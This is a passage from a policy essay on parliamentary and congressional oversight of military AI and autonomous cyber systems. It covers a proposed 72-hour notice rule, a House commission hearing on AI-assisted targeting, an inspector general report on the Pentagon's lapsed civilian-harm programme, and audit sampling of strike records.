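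Five of the six can receive at least some classified material, but at most one, the American committees, could lawfully receive notice of a particular operation as it begins. Malik and colleagues think governments agreed to share secrets in exchange for legislators' promise not to second-guess operations in progress.

The pattern is plausible, but the choice of bodies affects the result. Most of them supervise intelligence services, and armed forces often answer to a different committee. The German panel's limits are weak evidence about the defence committee, which has the powers of a committee of inquiry, and the Bundestag must normally approve armed deployments abroad in advance. Malik and colleagues scored the bodies themselves. To check the scores, they had three instances of a language model read the same laws. All three agreed that only the American committees clearly qualified, but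 they matched the human scores exactly in just 53 per cent of cells. Three instances of the same model may share the same mistakes, so this check adds less confidence than one by three lawyers would.

American rules also depend on how an operation is legally classified. The secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation", a category that mainly covers operations to kill or capture particular people. For military cyber operations, the same committees get one quarterly briefing covering all of them. A legislator could therefore learn of a raid on one person within two days but not learn for up to three months that software was spreading through a foreign power grid.

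### A 72-hour notice

Malik and colleagues propose that the government notify a designated committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber system that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt. The notice would confirm that officials had established who deployed and who commanded the system, and that somebody had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, but not the underlying intelligence.

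The committee could then meet in closed session to question the technical staff who had reviewed the system. This is the best part of the scheme, because it is much harder for several people to give consistent false answers about what they examined and who approved it than for one official to write a false summary. The committee would later publish a redacted finding. If the government gave no notice, a separate duty to report would apply.

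Malik and colleagues propose adapting a Canadian rule to protect operations in progress. A Canadian minister can stop the parliamentary security committee from reviewing an ongoing activity if the review would be harmful, but the minister must give reasons, and the restriction ends when the activity does. Under the proposal, the committee would still receive the notice at the start, and the minister could postpone only the detailed review.

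A government could evade an early version of the scheme by never completing the internal finding that triggers the notice. Malik and colleagues would therefore have the authorisation itself trigger the duty to give notice. They admit that legislators have little reason to do slow, secret work that wins no votes, and say they know of no direct test of whether questioning staff would keep notices honest. Governments could also exploit the exemption for defensive tools, because they can describe many attacks on foreign networks as defence.

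A cyber operation can do its damage in minutes, so the 72-hour deadline for notifying legislators lets them review a decision but not stop it. A single authorisation might also cover a system for years while its software and targets change.

The same deadline would not work for every strike that involves targeting software. At the pace of the war with Iran, American forces would have struck about 1,020 targets before the first notice was due. Requiring notice of each decision to put the software to a more dangerous use would be more useful. Such decisions are rare enough for a committee to examine each one, and they usually come before the harm.

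### An approval button

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, held the September hearing. It opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers not to shoot the men, who turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

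Ellison had information that was in no database, and a moment to use it. Mysyshyn argued that a person who approves an AI recommendation often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission. She wanted tests to put operators under realistic time pressure and check whether they can interrupt a system.

All five witnesses in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* came from human rights groups, research institutes or a university, so nobody spoke for the Pentagon or its suppliers. They did not blame AI for every problem, though. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. AI used that way might have flagged the wall that by 2016 separated the school in Minab from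 the Iranian naval compound beside it.

Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to collect data from its operations and check afterwards whether AI-assisted systems had identified the right targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon disclose whether AI was involved in its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties. This would add little work to an existing duty. But Congress would learn little from a yes or no when software plays some part in most strikes, so the Pentagon should also report what the software did and who checked it.

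More than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether Maven helped identify the Minab school as a target. American military investigators said US forces had probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by the time of the hearing. The school had its own website, so investigators should at least be able to establish whether anyone had looked for a website. Minority members can ask such questions, but normally only a committee's majority can compel an answer. Democrats will have that power in both chambers from January.

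### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon had been building a system to learn from such incidents. In August 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due for completion by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had not fully completed any by the deadline.

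Some of the delay was due to ordinary bad management. The steering committee took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions. It tracked progress with a tool in which each command reported its own progress, and a policy official told the inspectors that the data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but the inspectors could not access the tool to confirm this.

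In February 2025 two civilian leaders, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army, proposed eliminating or greatly shrinking the centre that led the work. By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, many of the specialists had left or moved to other jobs, and the Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents. The database was due to begin operating on 1 October 2025, five months before the war with Iran.

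Federal law still requires the centre and a policy on civilian casualties. The department legitimately asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement for the centre, but its officials let much of the programme lapse without waiting for an answer. The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that one was necessary. In the delegation model's terms, the chance of detection was high, but the penalty has so far been close to zero.

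Just Security reports doubts about the inspector general's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and the new one had earlier ties to it. If the office was protecting the administration, the situation is probably worse than it reported. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). The inspectors started their work before the administration took office, and they criticised the old steering committee as well as the later cuts, so the report does not read like a partisan attack.

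On the day the report became public, the American commander of the war with Iran said that the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers told Hegseth in a letter that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law, as The Intercept (2026) reported in August.

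The inspector general examined civilian harm from any cause. But overseers cannot determine whether software contributed to a mistaken strike unless they can establish whom the strike killed.

### Staff, access and records

Ministers and legislators each need their own small permanent staff who can read a test report and search a log, and whose careers do not depend on the armed services or the suppliers. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and now relies largely on the GAO. By interviewing AI project officials, the GAO found gaps the department had left, which shows that outsiders can do this work. The testing office, which lost half its staff, could supply evidence to both the minister and Congress if it regained them.

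Committees also need notice when officials authorise a dangerous new use, and the right to question the people who reviewed it. The opposition should hold some of these rights itself, because a president's own party may not want to ask questions. In Germany, a quarter of the defence committee's members can force it to open an inquiry. Such a rule would let a minority use inquiries to embarrass a government, and giving more people access would increase the risk of leaks. Closed sessions and a Canadian-style delay would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

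The records should show each recommendation, the operator's response, how old the data were, how long the operator examined them and whether anyone else objected. An independent office, such as the inspector general's, should hold a copy that the operating unit cannot change.

Overseers could check a random sample of records instead of reading every one. If analysts skipped a required check on 2 per cent of targets and the log showed each lapse, a sample of 150 records would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one lapse. American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and 150 is little more than 1 per cent of that. A few people could check a sample this size every month, even if nobody could supervise each strike as it happened.

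Overseers would need about 3,000 records to be equally confident of finding a fault that affects one target in 1,000. Sampling is therefore better suited to finding recurring problems than a single disaster such as the one in Minab. Overseers usually learn of such disasters from survivors, journalists and aid workers, and need somewhere to store their reports and compare them with the strike records. The database that the Army stopped funding was supposed to hold reports of civilian harm in a standard form.
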